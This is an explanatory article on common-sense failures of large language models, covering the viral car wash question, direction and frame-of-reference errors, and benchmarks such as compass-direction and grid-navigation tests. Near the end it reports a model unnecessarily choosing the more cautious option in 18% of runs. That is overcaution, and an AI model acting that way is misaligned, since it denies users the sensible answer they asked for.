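# Common-sense failures of large language models, and whether successive releases remove them

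## What counts as a common-sense failure, and how models change between releases

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can advise the owner of a broken boat to walk to the repair dock because it is only 100 metres away, even though that would leave the boat behind. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, on five questions of this type, and the model got all five wrong.

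A common-sense failure is a wrong answer to a question that most adults without special training answer correctly and quickly. These failures attract attention because language models do well at much harder work. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) notes that models have succeeded in mathematics and scientific discovery but also failed in seemingly simple situations.

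A claim about what most adults can answer has to be checked. Tang wrote 100 questions that an average adult should answer within seconds and that have one determinable answer, but had no formal human baseline, meaning the score of a sample of people on the same questions. Hardly anyone would ask for a baseline on the boat question, but it matters more for others. In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) had 2,046 people judge 4,407 short statements, and nearly half of those who saw "Eighty percent of success is showing up" disagreed with it. They also cite audits of common-sense tests in which relabelling contradicted up to a quarter of the official answers, so a model that fails such an item may only have disagreed with the person who wrote it.

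Several other kinds of wrong answer are not common-sense failures. A model that cannot give the opening hours of a village library lacks knowledge that most adults also lack. A model that cites a nonexistent court ruling has invented a fact, and a reader would have to search the records to find out. An answer may also be wrong on only one of two reasonable readings of the question. If a ball lies to the left of a parked car, for example, "left" may mean the viewer's left or the car's own.

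The boat question is different because models seem to have the fact that their answers overlook. Tang argues that they fail to activate this knowledge in context. This is an inference from the answers, but a simple test is to ask a model separately whether a boat has to be at the dock for its repair. If the model says yes but still tells the owner to walk, it had the fact and did not apply it.

### Direction errors

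Some common-sense failures are direction errors, in which a model has the right elements but gets their direction or order wrong. For example, it may say that a walker who faces north and turns right is heading west instead of east. Told that Ann taught Ben, it may name Ben as the teacher. It can also say that wet streets cause rain, or mistake an increase for a decrease. A related failure is the reversal curse, in which a model trained on "A is B" cannot supply "B is A". In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Ernest Davis and Gary Marcus report that an OpenAI model, which Davis tested on spatial and physical questions in about 2024, confused the upswing of a pendulum with the downswing, and two things moving apart with two things moving together.

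Spatial questions need careful wording because every direction depends on a frame of reference, which can be the compass, the speaker's body, or an object's own front and back. The sentence about the ball beside the car is ambiguous because it doesn't specify the frame. When a question does specify the frame, a wrong answer of "left" is an error.

### How a model is made, and what a new release can change

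A language model uses a very large set of numbers, called parameters, to assign a probability to every possible next word in a text (strictly, every next token, which may be only part of a word). The first stage of training goes through an enormous body of text and adjusts the parameters to make each actual next word more probable. These adjustments are meant to lower the sum of −log p(next word | preceding words) over all positions in the text.

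That formula has no term for truth. Training on it favours whatever predicts text, and in most text a short distance goes with walking. Tang attributes the error to this. The 100 metres act as a surface cue, a feature of the wording that usually goes with one answer but is misleading here. The explanation is plausible, but it is inferred from the pattern of wrong answers, not from an inspection of the training data.

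The developer next has people write good answers to sample requests and trains the model on those. People also compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. A second program learns to predict their choices, and further training shifts the language model towards answers that this program scores highly. Through this process the model also picks up human raters' biases, according to work cited by Song and colleagues.

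A later stage, reinforcement learning on checkable answers, doesn't need a person to grade each attempt. The model makes many attempts at a problem with a known answer or a coding task with automatic tests. A checker marks the attempts, and training makes the successful kind of output more likely. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) describes the aim as raising the single-attempt success rate on tasks that a model already solves some of the time. The model learns little from a problem if every attempt fails. A person or program also has to supply the problems and the answer key.

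Developers use this method heavily for reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These steps give the model text to draw on that it wouldn't have if it answered at once. The model predicts each word from the text before it, including its own, so writing "the boat has to be at the dock" influences its final answer.

A chatbot's answers also depend on its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the company places before the user's message. The company can rewrite these instructions overnight without changing the model's parameters. Tang sent each question without a system prompt, so the scores are for the models alone, and people using a chatbot may see different results.

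A new release can differ in any of these respects, and outsiders usually do not learn which. Suppose the next version correctly tells the boat owner to go by water. The developer may have found a general fix, a change in training that also removes similar errors nobody listed. Or it may have applied a targeted fix, which corrects this known error but not similar ones. The training data may also contain the test questions or close copies of them, which is called contamination and can raise a score without anyone intending it. The correct answer looks the same in all these cases, and the obvious way to tell them apart is to ask new questions of the same type that have never appeared in public.

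### Accuracy and consistency

Language models normally pick each word partly at random, so the same question can get a right answer in one run and a wrong answer in the next. Researchers therefore ask each question repeatedly and report both accuracy, the share of all runs in which the answer is right, and consistency, the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every run.

Suppose a model answers ten questions ten times each. It gets five questions right every time and the other five right six times each, for 80 correct answers out of 100. Its accuracy is 80%, but its consistency, the share of questions it gets right every time, is 50%. Accuracy would also be 80% if the model always got eight questions right and always failed the other two (consistency 80%), or if it got each question right eight times out of ten (consistency zero). Accuracy alone therefore can't distinguish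 a model that always fails the same two questions from one that sometimes fails any of them.

Measured consistency also depends on how many runs the tester makes, so two studies with different numbers of runs can report different consistency for the same model. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) gives the general estimate. If a model answers a question correctly in c of m runs, the chance that k runs picked at random from them are all correct is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is then averaged over all questions. In the example above, the average is 80% for one run, 67% for two, 51% for five and 50% for ten.

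The best model in Tang's test, Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking, reached 80.3% accuracy and 74.0% consistency, while GPT-4o Mini reached 39.7% and 24.0%. Tang reports ten runs per question, but also a total of 300 responses to 100 questions, which is three runs each. The scores for single categories fit three runs better than ten. If Tang used three runs, consistency would probably have been lower with ten.

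Rankings can also change with the measure of success. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) tested models twenty times on each of 507 business tasks, which are not common-sense questions. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on single attempts (58.31%) but second on tasks completed all twenty times (46.89%). Kimi K3 completed 93.89% of the tasks at least once but only 17.60% every time.

### Early work on machine common sense

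The problem of giving computers common sense is some sixty years older than today's chatbots. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", presented a plan for tackling it at a symposium in Teddington, England, which a progress report by McCarthy and Minsky dates to November 1958. The printed version, *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960), proposed a program called the advice taker, which would store facts as sentences of formal logic. McCarthy considered a program to have common sense if it drew, unaided, a sufficiently wide range of immediate consequences from new statements and what it already had in memory.

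McCarthy's worked example is about walking and driving. A man is at his desk at home, his car is also at home, and he wants to get to the airport. The premises include at(I, desk), at(car, home), walkable(home), drivable(county) and a rule that he can drive only if he is at the car. From these the program should derive its first action, do(go(desk, car, walking)).

The logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who was in the audience, objected that a taxi might be cheaper and that the time of the flight surely mattered. His main objection was that a machine with millions of facts in memory would still need a way to pick out the relevant ones. McCarthy's paper only tentatively sketched how to do that. Language models work nothing like the advice taker, but on the boat question they have much the same trouble picking out the relevant facts.

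Terry Winograd, in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program*, described a system that used general information about the world, as well as grammar, to interpret English sentences. His 1972 thesis contains an example that later became a test: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" refers to the councilmen. Replacing "feared" with "advocated" makes "they" refer to the demonstrators, though the grammar stays the same.

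*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) describes the history of a test that Hector Levesque proposed in 2010. The test is made of sentence pairs in which a changed word changes the correct answer, and it uses one sentence from each pair, chosen at random. This guards against surface cues, because a cue that does not depend on the changed word gives the same answer for both sentences and so does no better than guessing, which scores 50%. The designers expected people to score close to 100%. At a competition in 2016, no program did much better than chance, but by November 2019 one had reached 90.1%.

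Davis and Leora Morgenstern had helped to build the test, but the paper they co-wrote concludes that solving the puzzles is no substitute for common sense. Douglas Hofstadter had predicted this in a 2011 email, warning that engineers would find clever tricks for this one type of sentence. Davis also wrote 60 more puzzles in 2015 but never published them, a precaution that now looks sensible because the main collection had long been on the web.

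Davis and Marcus surveyed the field in 2015. By their later account, they found common sense still unsolved, doubted that any single technique would be enough, and asked for more tests. Marcus and Davis also write that "any one example can be fixed." The specific mistakes they recorded with GPT-3 in 2020 were gone from its successors, they report, but other basic mistakes kept turning up.

### Three questions, and who does the correcting

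Arguments about these failures often conflate three questions that can have different answers: whether errors become fewer, whether models reach the human level, and whether people have to keep supplying corrections. On Tang's questions, GPT-4o was right in 39.7% of runs and the later GPT-5.4 in 70.7%, so errors became fewer on this test. No sample of people took the test, so it is unknown how far 70.7% is below the score of ordinary people. It is also unclear from the improvement whether OpenAI had people correct such answers one by one or changed something more general.

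The human level also varies from person to person. Nguyen and colleagues measured how closely 35 models, most of them now old, and each human participant agreed with majority opinion. Twenty-five models fell below the human median. The highest-ranked model did as well as or better than 64.5% of the participants, but still trailed the rest.

Supervision can happen in training or in use. In training, people write, correct or grade examples from which a model learns, and their work can improve answers for every later user. In use, people check or correct a model's work before it takes effect. The boat owner who rejects the advice and sails to the dock has supervised one answer, but the next owner may get the same advice. A developer could need less and less supervision in training while its customers still need supervision in use, partly because nobody can write a correction in advance for every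 situation in the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common.

Either kind of supervision can call for experts or lay people. By definition, a lay person can correct a common-sense failure on a standalone question, but the same slip can be much harder to see inside professional work. For example, a model summarising a drug trial might report a rise in some blood value where the data show a fall. Any adult knows the difference between a rise and a fall, but it may take a clinician to notice the error.

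## Single questions that became public tests

In February 2026 a question about a car wash spread across social media and became the best-known example of a common-sense failure. It begins "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ends "Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon post by the user Kévin on 15 February. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) reports that Kévin tried it on Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral, and all four told him to walk.

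### Opper's test of 53 models

Four days later the company Opper published a more systematic version in Wunderlich's *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*. Wunderlich sent the exact question to 53 models without a system prompt. Each model had to choose "drive" or "walk" and fill in a field for its reasoning. Opper sells access to many companies' models through one gateway, and the article recommends that kind of service, but readers can download the data from every run.

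On the first run, 42 models chose "walk" and 11 chose "drive", the right answer. Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times. Five were right all ten times: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Another 33 were wrong all ten times. The share of right answers hardly changed, from 11 of 53 (21%) to 106 of 530 (20%), although Wunderlich writes that the results got worse. The repeats mainly changed which models did well. Perplexity's Sonar was right on the first run but in none of the repeats, while GLM-4.7 was wrong on the first run but right in six of the repeats.

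Newer models did not always do better. GPT-5 was right seven times out of ten, but its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were wrong every time. Wunderlich used each provider's default settings, so the amount of reasoning may have differed between models.

Some right answers came with bad reasoning. Sonar's first answer included the argument that driving 50 metres pollutes less than walking, because walking burns calories and producing food takes energy. Its answers in the ten later runs included the same argument but concluded "walk".

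The survey company Rapidata put the question to 10,000 people with the same two options, and 71.5% said "drive", far fewer than Wunderlich had expected. The article says that people beat 48 of the 53 models, but its counts give 46, because seven models scored 80% or higher. A wrong answer still fits the definition of a common-sense failure, since most adults get the question right. But more than a quarter of these people got it wrong, so a model that occasionally does so isn't necessarily below the human level.

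### What changes the answer

Li and colleagues measured the effect of the distance in seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. They varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and calculated

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive),

where p is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. A positive s means that it favours walking. They did the same for a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is near.

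If a model decided by whether the car had to be there, s for the car wash would be negative and would not change with distance. None of the seven models showed this pattern. Their scores for the car wash fell with distance much as their scores for coffee did, but were lower by a roughly constant amount that differed from model to model. Six models preferred walking to the car wash at 100 metres and switched to driving somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The seventh, GPT-OSS-120B, preferred driving at every distance, but it had only a weak preference for walking even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

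This is better evidence than the wrong answers alone that a short distance acts as a surface cue, but it describes behaviour, not the mechanism inside the model. The results also depend on the set-up. GPT-OSS-120B, the only model that Li and colleagues found to favour the right answer, was right only once in ten runs in Opper's test, where the distance was 50 metres and the model had to give its reasoning.

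Extra facts and instructions can also affect the answer. Jo, developer of the interview-coaching product InterviewMate, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a distance of 100 metres. One version of the instructions included the fact that the user's car was in the driveway. Another told the model to work through four steps: situation, task, action and result. A follow-up paper, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the four steps placed in InterviewMate's own system prompt, which had grown to more than 60 lines.

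| Instructions | Model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role of an expert adviser | Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 20 |
| Role, and facts about the user and the car | Sonnet 4.5 | 6 of 20 |
| Role and four steps | Sonnet 4.5 | 17 of 20 |
| Role, four steps and facts | Sonnet 4.5 | 19 of 20 |
| Role and four steps | Sonnet 4.6 | 100 of 100 |
| Four steps inside the product's prompt, first user profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 0 of 20 |
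| Four steps inside the product's prompt, second user profile | Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 20 |

The four steps made Sonnet 4.5 write down the purpose of the trip before it answered, but gave it no new information. It described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 right answers, and as getting the person there in the three wrong ones.

Sonnet 4.5 without instructions also corrected itself in 95% of cases when Jo asked how the car would get washed if its owner walked. Jo acknowledges that this question is a strong hint, but the result is hard to reconcile with Wunderlich's claim that the correct answer "isn't accessible" to the 33 models that never gave it, since Sonnet 4.5 was one of them.

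Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* with other impossible tasks, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Models that had gone along with a task could often supply the relevant fact once the researchers removed the misleading framing. But the researchers ran this check only on cases where the model had already noticed the problem, so it doesn't show how much the models knew in the other cases.

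In the follow-up, Jo warns about hidden instructions. The product's prompt included the instruction "lead with specifics", and Jo thinks this made the model commit to an answer before reasoning. One reply opened with "Short answer: Walk" and then correctly explained that the car had to be there. This explanation is plausible for that reply, but the long prompt differed from the short one in many other ways, such as casting the model as a candidate in a job interview. Jo would have had to remove only that instruction to show that it was the cause.

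Switching reasoning on often helps. *The Carwash Test, Part II* (Horrocks, 2026) tested consumer apps with a slightly different question, in which the car is dirty and the car wash is 100 feet away. *The Carwash Test*, which describes the method, specifies a fresh chat for each run and counts only the first answer. By 3 May Horrocks had recorded 89 runs, 34 of them wrong. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 failed with reasoning off and passed with it on.

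There were exceptions. GPT-5.4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6-Plus failed in both settings. In April, DeepSeek R1 reached the right answer in its written reasoning, but then treated the question as a riddle and told the user to walk. xAI's Grok 4.3 passed in its fast and expert modes but failed in its automatic mode, in which the product decides how long to reason. Someone who opens an app and types the question may therefore get a worse answer than the model can give.

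Horrocks also found that GPT-5.2 with reasoning off failed in ChatGPT but passed in Microsoft Copilot, and attributes this to the different product around the model. But for Copilot, Horrocks added an instruction to use no searches or files and to answer "using only your own reasoning", which may have helped it pass.

### Is the question underspecified?

Some people blame the question. IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think* quotes one who called it a "stupid and unclear example". The question never says where the car is. The car might already be at the car wash, or its owner might only want to book an appointment. If the car is at home, the question is an odd one to ask, so a listener might assume some unusual circumstance in which walking makes sense.

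A blog post, *The Car Wash Test*, answers this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation. If a speaker mentions no special circumstances, the listener should assume the usual ones, here that the car is with its owner and in working order. Most of Rapidata's respondents evidently assumed this without extra context. The other 28.5% may have understood the question differently or pressed a button without much thought.

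Li and colleagues asked trained, paid raters about 100 similar everyday choices, each with a hidden requirement, and 96.5% of their ratings were right. This suggests that attentive people have little trouble with such questions. The figure somewhat overstates how well people do, because the researchers kept only the scenarios on which the raters largely agreed.

Jo's experiment tests the objection more directly. If Sonnet 4.5 had answered "walk" because the car might already be at the car wash, adding to the prompt that the car was in the driveway should have corrected the answer, but the model still got 14 of 20 runs wrong.

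The reasons that models gave Wunderlich also tend to count against the objection, since they were mostly about the short distance, saving fuel and the environment. One answer, from Claude Opus 4.5, does fit the other reading, in which the car is already at the car wash. It advised the user to walk there and then drive the car through.

Opper has since built a tool that puts a question to models selected from more than 200 (Wunderlich, *About the AI Roundtable*). Two polls made with it reword the car wash question. In one of them, Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, the options were to walk or to "take my car", and all six models, including GPT-5.4, chose the car. The new wording draws attention to the car and also implies that the car is with its owner, so either change could explain the result.

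The other poll, Opper's *我要洗车,是开车去,还是走路去?*, asks in Chinese whether to drive or walk to wash the car, without giving a distance or saying where the car is. All seven models chose to drive, as one would expect if the distance were the main problem. But these are single polls of a few models, and the second also changed the language.

Ambiguity may explain part of the human result and a few of the models' answers, but not why Sonnet 4.5 kept failing after it was told where the car was.

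### Letters, decimals and an upside-down cup

The car wash question had predecessors. In 2024 many chatbots said that "strawberry" contains two r's, when it contains three. They made this mistake because models take in text as tokens (words or parts of words), which don't show them the individual letters. A model has to have learned the spelling from other text. It can get round the problem by writing out the letters one by one before it counts, as reasoning models often do.

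In the same year, models often said that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. One likely cause is that 9.11 comes after 9.9 in some texts, such as lists of software versions and manuals with numbered sections. Newer models generally get both questions right, but contamination may be part of the reason, since the correct answers are now widely available on the web.

The IBM article describes a more recent case. Phil Nguyen, who makes videos about chatbots, told several of them that he had a cup with a sealed top and an open bottom, and asked how to drink from it. They answered that he couldn't, although he only needed to turn the cup over. ChatGPT kept giving this answer even after receiving a photo of the cup.

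In Horrocks's batch of 3 May, well after the car wash question had gone viral, 21 of 51 runs gave the wrong answer. Marina Danilevsky, a research scientist at IBM, says that models will no longer fail either this question or the cup question because "It's been learned," but her claim is too sweeping for the car wash.

### Cases from autumn 2026

New examples keep appearing. In autumn 2026, a parent published an exchange in which a ninth-grade pupil gave Claude a geometry problem with a diagram. Three angles measured 3x + 15, 4x − 5 and 5y degrees. Claude correctly treated the first two as equal, which gives x = 20 and an angle of 75 degrees. According to the parent, the diagram showed that the third angle was also 75 degrees, so y was 15. Claude took it for the neighbouring angle of 105 degrees and answered 21. It defended this answer twice, once on the grounds that the angle looked wider,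 before the pupil got it to recheck the angle's position.

Many adults would need a moment to remember the algebra, so the whole problem doesn't count as a common-sense question. Claude made its mistake in a simpler step, seeing which angle the label belonged to, where it had the right elements in the wrong position. The parent says only that it was a consumer version of Claude.

Upworthy reports on a video in which the content creator Husk asks a talking, animated AI tutor how many times the letter e occurs in "seventeen". The tutor spells the word S-E-V-E-E-N and counts three. When Husk gives the correct spelling, it objects that he has added a T. It later spells the word correctly but still answers three, although there are four.

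Upworthy does not name the tutoring product or the model behind it. A spoken tutor has to reply quickly, so its maker may have chosen a small model or switched reasoning off. Chris Hay, another IBM scientist, says that models that fail the car wash question are typically small or have reasoning switched off. Neither autumn case therefore shows that the best models available at the time would make the same mistake.

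The car wash results similarly do not cover models released since the summer. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, among the newest models in these studies, were already in consumer apps by early May 2026.

### What one case can show

One wrong answer is enough to show that a failure exists. If a tutoring product misspells "seventeen", it has this failure even if other models spell well.

A widely shared wrong answer doesn't show how common the failure is. People share wrong answers because they are funny, and a correct answer gives them little reason to post a screenshot. Researchers also select for failure. Wu and colleagues built their 1,145 questions by rewriting drafts and keeping versions that a strong reasoning model failed. The best of the 12 models they then tested, Claude Opus 4.7, avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases. They say the collection is meant to expose weaknesses, not to estimate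 how often they occur in everyday use.

Even repeated runs of one question leave a lot of uncertainty. If the runs are independent, a model that is right 75% of the time has about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of getting ten out of ten, and a model that is right 20% of the time has about an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of getting zero out of ten. With 53 models in the test, a few such results would be unsurprising.

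Changes between releases are even harder to judge from single runs. Horrocks reports that Mistral 3 was right in two of three modes in March and its replacement, Mistral Medium 3.5, was right in none in May. With one run per mode, the difference could be a real decline or chance.

When a model later passes a test it once failed, the reason is also unclear. DeepSeek R1 failed Horrocks's test in April and passed it in May, after an update. Horrocks doesn't claim to know whether the update had anything to do with the test. Developers may have fixed that specific question or the broader weakness, or the question may have been in the training data.

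Li and colleagues also suggest that a model may simply have learned that "drive" is the safe answer to this kind of question. They propose checking this by asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card. A model that takes account of whether the car is needed should answer "walk", so a model that says "drive" out of habit will get it wrong.

They applied this idea to their 100 scenarios, each with one version that included the hidden requirement and one that didn't, and tested ten models as of July 2026. Some clearly had not generalized from the car wash question. When asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tyres put on their car, the models answered "drive" only 46% of the time on average.

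Claude Opus 4.6, which had been right in all of Opper's runs, did much better. It made the right choice in almost every run when the requirement applied, so its success extended well beyond the one famous question. But it also chose the more cautious option unnecessarily in 18% of runs when the requirement didn't apply, compared with 10% for the human raters. Some of its right answers may therefore come from caution rather than from noticing what the task requires.

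## Tests of compass directions and left and right

The car wash question tests a model on one situation, whereas a computer program can write thousands of questions about directions and work out the answers. Suppose someone is walking south along the east shore of a lake and wants to know which direction the lake is in. The east shore is the lake's eastern edge, so the lake is to the west. If they were on the east shore of an island, the sea would be to the east. The two questions have almost the same wording but opposite answers, and the direction of the walk doesn't affect either one.

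### Lakes, islands and a road

Cohn and Blackwell (2024), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, built a test from six question templates. Two are about someone walking by a lake and two about someone walking on an island, and in one of each pair the walker turns round and heads back. In the fifth, someone is at the edge of a park, and the model has to say where the bandstand in the middle is from there. In the sixth, someone walks east along the south side of an east-west road, and the model has to say in which direction the road is (the intended answer is north).

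A program filled in each template with the four main compass directions and the four between them, such as north-east. Once it had chosen a shore, only two directions of travel were possible, because the path along an east shore runs north or south. It also used ten ways of moving, from walking to unicycling, and six grammatical persons, from "I am" to "they are". This gives

6 × 8 × 2 × 10 × 6 = 5,760 questions.

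A model that picked one of the eight directions at random would be right 12.5% of the time. The researchers asked each question in a new chat and told the model to reply with the direction only.

In 2024, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highest of eight models, with 59.5%. A year later, Cohn and Blackwell (2025) reported results for 28 models in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions, Revisited*, and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 reached 92%. The comparison somewhat favours o1, because the models were told to give only the direction. This left the older models no room to work out the answer, while o1 could reason before its visible reply. The researchers now advise against part of that instruction for this reason.

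Most of o1's remaining errors were on the road question, where it scored 55%. Each template makes up a sixth of the test, so o1's overall score of 92% means it got about 99% on the other five. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 41% on the road question, which puts it at about 63% on the others.

The road question is also the one with doubtful wording, since "In which direction is the road?" can mean where the road is from the walker or which way it runs. Cohn and Blackwell acknowledge that adding "from you" would have been clearer, but doubt that the wording alone explains the low scores. The wrong answers suggest that it explains a lot. In the 2024 test, 1,762 answers did not name one of the eight directions as instructed, and 1,595 of them were answers to the road question, typically phrases like "east-west", which describe how the road runs.

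GPT-4.5 got every road question wrong and every other question right. Cohn and Blackwell call this suspicious and wonder whether OpenAI had trained the model on their test, which had been public since 2024. But if the training data had included all the questions and answers, GPT-4.5 should have done well on the road questions too. 91% of its answers to those questions were 90 degrees off, along the line of the road, and the rest repeated the description of the road. A model that could do the task but always took the road question to be about the road's direction would produce the same split. Training on only some of the templates could also explain the results, since one of the researchers had used three of the non-road templates as examples in talks.

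### The pattern of the errors

If models simply mixed up lakes and islands, their answers would be off by 180 degrees. That was the most common error in five models, including o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 11 models the most common error was 90 degrees, which Cohn and Blackwell take as a sign that the confusion is not systematic. But some models may be repeating the direction of travel given in the question. On the east shore of a lake, an answer that is 90 degrees off is north or south, and one of these is the direction of travel. Counting how often the wrong answer matches that direction would test this.

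In 2024, models also had trouble with questions in which the walker turns back. There were 628 questions that none of the eight models answered correctly. Of these, 368 were about the road, 227 were about a lake or island with the walker turning back, and only 33 came from the three templates that have neither a road nor a turn. Turning round swaps a walker's left and right but doesn't change the compass direction of the lake, so a model that adjusts its answer for the turn is misapplying a rule for left and right.

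Other errors are harder to explain. GPT-4 Turbo answered "east" 212 times when the correct answer was "west", but never answered "west" when it was "east". A model that applied one rule to every direction should not favour east over west. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was right more often when the answer was south-east (82.5%) than when it was north (61.4%), although nearly all models did better overall on the four main directions.

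Scores also shifted with wording that doesn't affect the answer. GPT-3.5 Turbo did best when the person was walking or hiking and worst when they were unicycling, racing or driving. It also did better with "he is" than with "she is". Cohn and Blackwell argue that such details would not affect a model that was truly reasoning. Small differences may be due to chance, especially for o1, which they ran only once because a run cost $458.

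### Formal compass relations

*QSTRBench* (Cohn and Blackwell, 2026) gives newer models a harder test, based on formal systems of relations in space and time. Each system has a fixed set of relations, exactly one of which holds between any two things. The compass system has nine relations: the eight directions and "in the same place". In this system, "north" means due north.

Some questions ask for the reverse of a relation. If x is north of y, then y is south of x. Others combine two relations. If x is north of y and y is north of z, then x is north of z. But if x is north of y and y is *south* of z, then x could be north of z, south of it or in the same place, and the model has to name all three possibilities. A third type asks which relation can come next when things move gradually. For example, a point due north of another can drift to the north-east, but it can't reach due east without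 passing through another relation first.

The test has 1,806 questions, 99 of them on the compass system, and gives no credit for partly correct answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 6% overall, and GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, scored 92%. GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every compass question correctly, and GPT-5.2 with the longer reasoning did so in all three runs. GPT-4o still got the question with two norths wrong. GPT-5.2 was less reliable on a system with 22 relations between regions, where its accuracy was 78% but it was right in every run on only 67% of the questions.

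GPT-5 scored 90% and GPT-5.2 scored 89% on its default setting, but GPT-5.1, released between them, scored 22%. Cohn and Blackwell note that GPT-5.1 was the first OpenAI model to adjust the length of its own reasoning. It produced an average of 24 tokens per question, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5. The drop is therefore probably due to how little GPT-5.1 reasoned by default, and need not mean that it had lost an ability.

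These are specialist exercises that many adults would struggle with. But they show that by the end of 2025 the best models could correctly apply compass relations in both directions and combine them, at least when the question spelled out the rules.

### Three frames of reference

Left and right are harder than compass directions because they depend on which way a person or object is facing. The table gives linguists' names for the three frames of reference and applies them to the ball beside the parked car. In this example, you are facing north and looking at the front of the car, so the car faces south, and the ball is west of the car.

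| Frame | What it uses | Where the ball is | What would change the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Fixed directions, such as the compass | West of the car | Only moving the ball or the car |
| Relative | The viewer's body | Left of the car | Walking round to the far side |
| Intrinsic | The object's own front and back | On the car's right | Turning the car round |

Speakers of different languages prefer different frames of reference. Guugu Yimithirr, an Australian Aboriginal language, has no words for left and right, and its speakers mainly use compass directions.

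A reasonable answer can be marked wrong when a question doesn't specify a frame of reference. Cohn and Blackwell also tried 100 easier questions in 2024, and every model got more than 80% of them right. There was only one question that all eight models got wrong. It asks for the direction of a VIP section on the left side of a stadium with a north-facing entrance. The official answer is east, which is correct for someone who walks in through the entrance and so faces south. The models all answered west, which is correct if "left" means the left of the stadium itself, with the entrance as its front. Since the question allows either reading, their answer isn't a common-sense failure by the definition used here.

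### Moving through a grid

*Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) uses text-only questions about movements on a coordinate grid, with the frame of reference fixed in advance. In one version the directions stay constant, as on a compass, so "right" always means a higher first coordinate and "forward" a higher second one. In the other version the directions turn with the person's body.

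Suppose a person at (0, 0) faces up the grid and has to go "right 2, forward 1". With fixed directions, the person ends at (2, 1). With body-centred directions, the person turns right, walks two steps to (2, 0) and, still facing right, steps forward to (3, 0).

In the hardest navigation task, the model instead received a path as a list of coordinates and had to write the instructions for it, with every step correct. In another task, it only had to translate compass directions into left, right, forward and backward, without coordinates. Each task had 100 test questions.

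| Model | Path to fixed directions | Path to body-centred directions | Compass to body-centred directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 6% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 47% | 53% |
| GPT-4o | 89% | 67% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B after extra training | 57% | 61% | 99% |

Qwen2.5 72B made no mistakes with fixed directions but failed more than half of the body-centred paths, so its problem wasn't reading coordinates. GPT-4o's written reasoning shows one way the error happens. In a long sequence, it was facing left on the grid and had to turn right, which should have left it facing up. It concluded that it was facing right, as if "right" were a fixed direction. It handled the same turn correctly in shorter sequences.

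If a block stands between a viewer and a tower, English speakers normally say that the block is in front of the tower, but many models said it was behind. That would be correct if the tower had a front and faced away from the viewer, so this is another confusion of frames of reference. On questions about where one object is relative to another from a viewer's position, Gemini 3 Pro scored 93 out of 100 and GPT-4o scored 65.5, on a scale that gives credit for partly correct answers.

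Gemini 3 Pro's navigation scores stayed perfect on longer routes and on turns that didn't follow the grid lines. However, it scored only 62 on the same scale when the researchers combined the tasks, so that it had to follow body-centred instructions, pick out two structures from a list of blocks and say where one was relative to the other. Some of its errors came from mixing up similar shapes, but it also confused front and back.

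Sidhu and Hockenmaier trained the small Llama model on generated examples with written-out reasoning (last row of the table). Its score for body-centred paths rose from 6% to 61%, while its score for fixed directions fell from 69% to 57%. The training and test questions came from the same generator, so the gain shows that a small model can learn this task, but not that it would give better directions in a real street.

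### Viewpoints in eight languages

*Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?* (Pan, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on descriptions of household scenes. Its benchmark, MentalMap, starts with simple facts about objects and goes on to questions about viewpoint, such as converting a direction in the room into a direction from where someone is standing. The benchmark covers English, Spanish, German, Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic and Thai.

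Accuracy fell sharply on viewpoint questions in every language. DeepSeek-V4-Flash got about 89% of the simple facts right in English. On viewpoint questions it scored 10.2% when it answered directly and 42.7% when the prompt asked it to reason first. The same prompt lowered the score of the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B by 15.6 percentage points. GPT-4o had the highest average on viewpoint questions across the eight languages, at 29.3%. The benchmark did not test models trained for long reasoning with their reasoning mode on, so its scores are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

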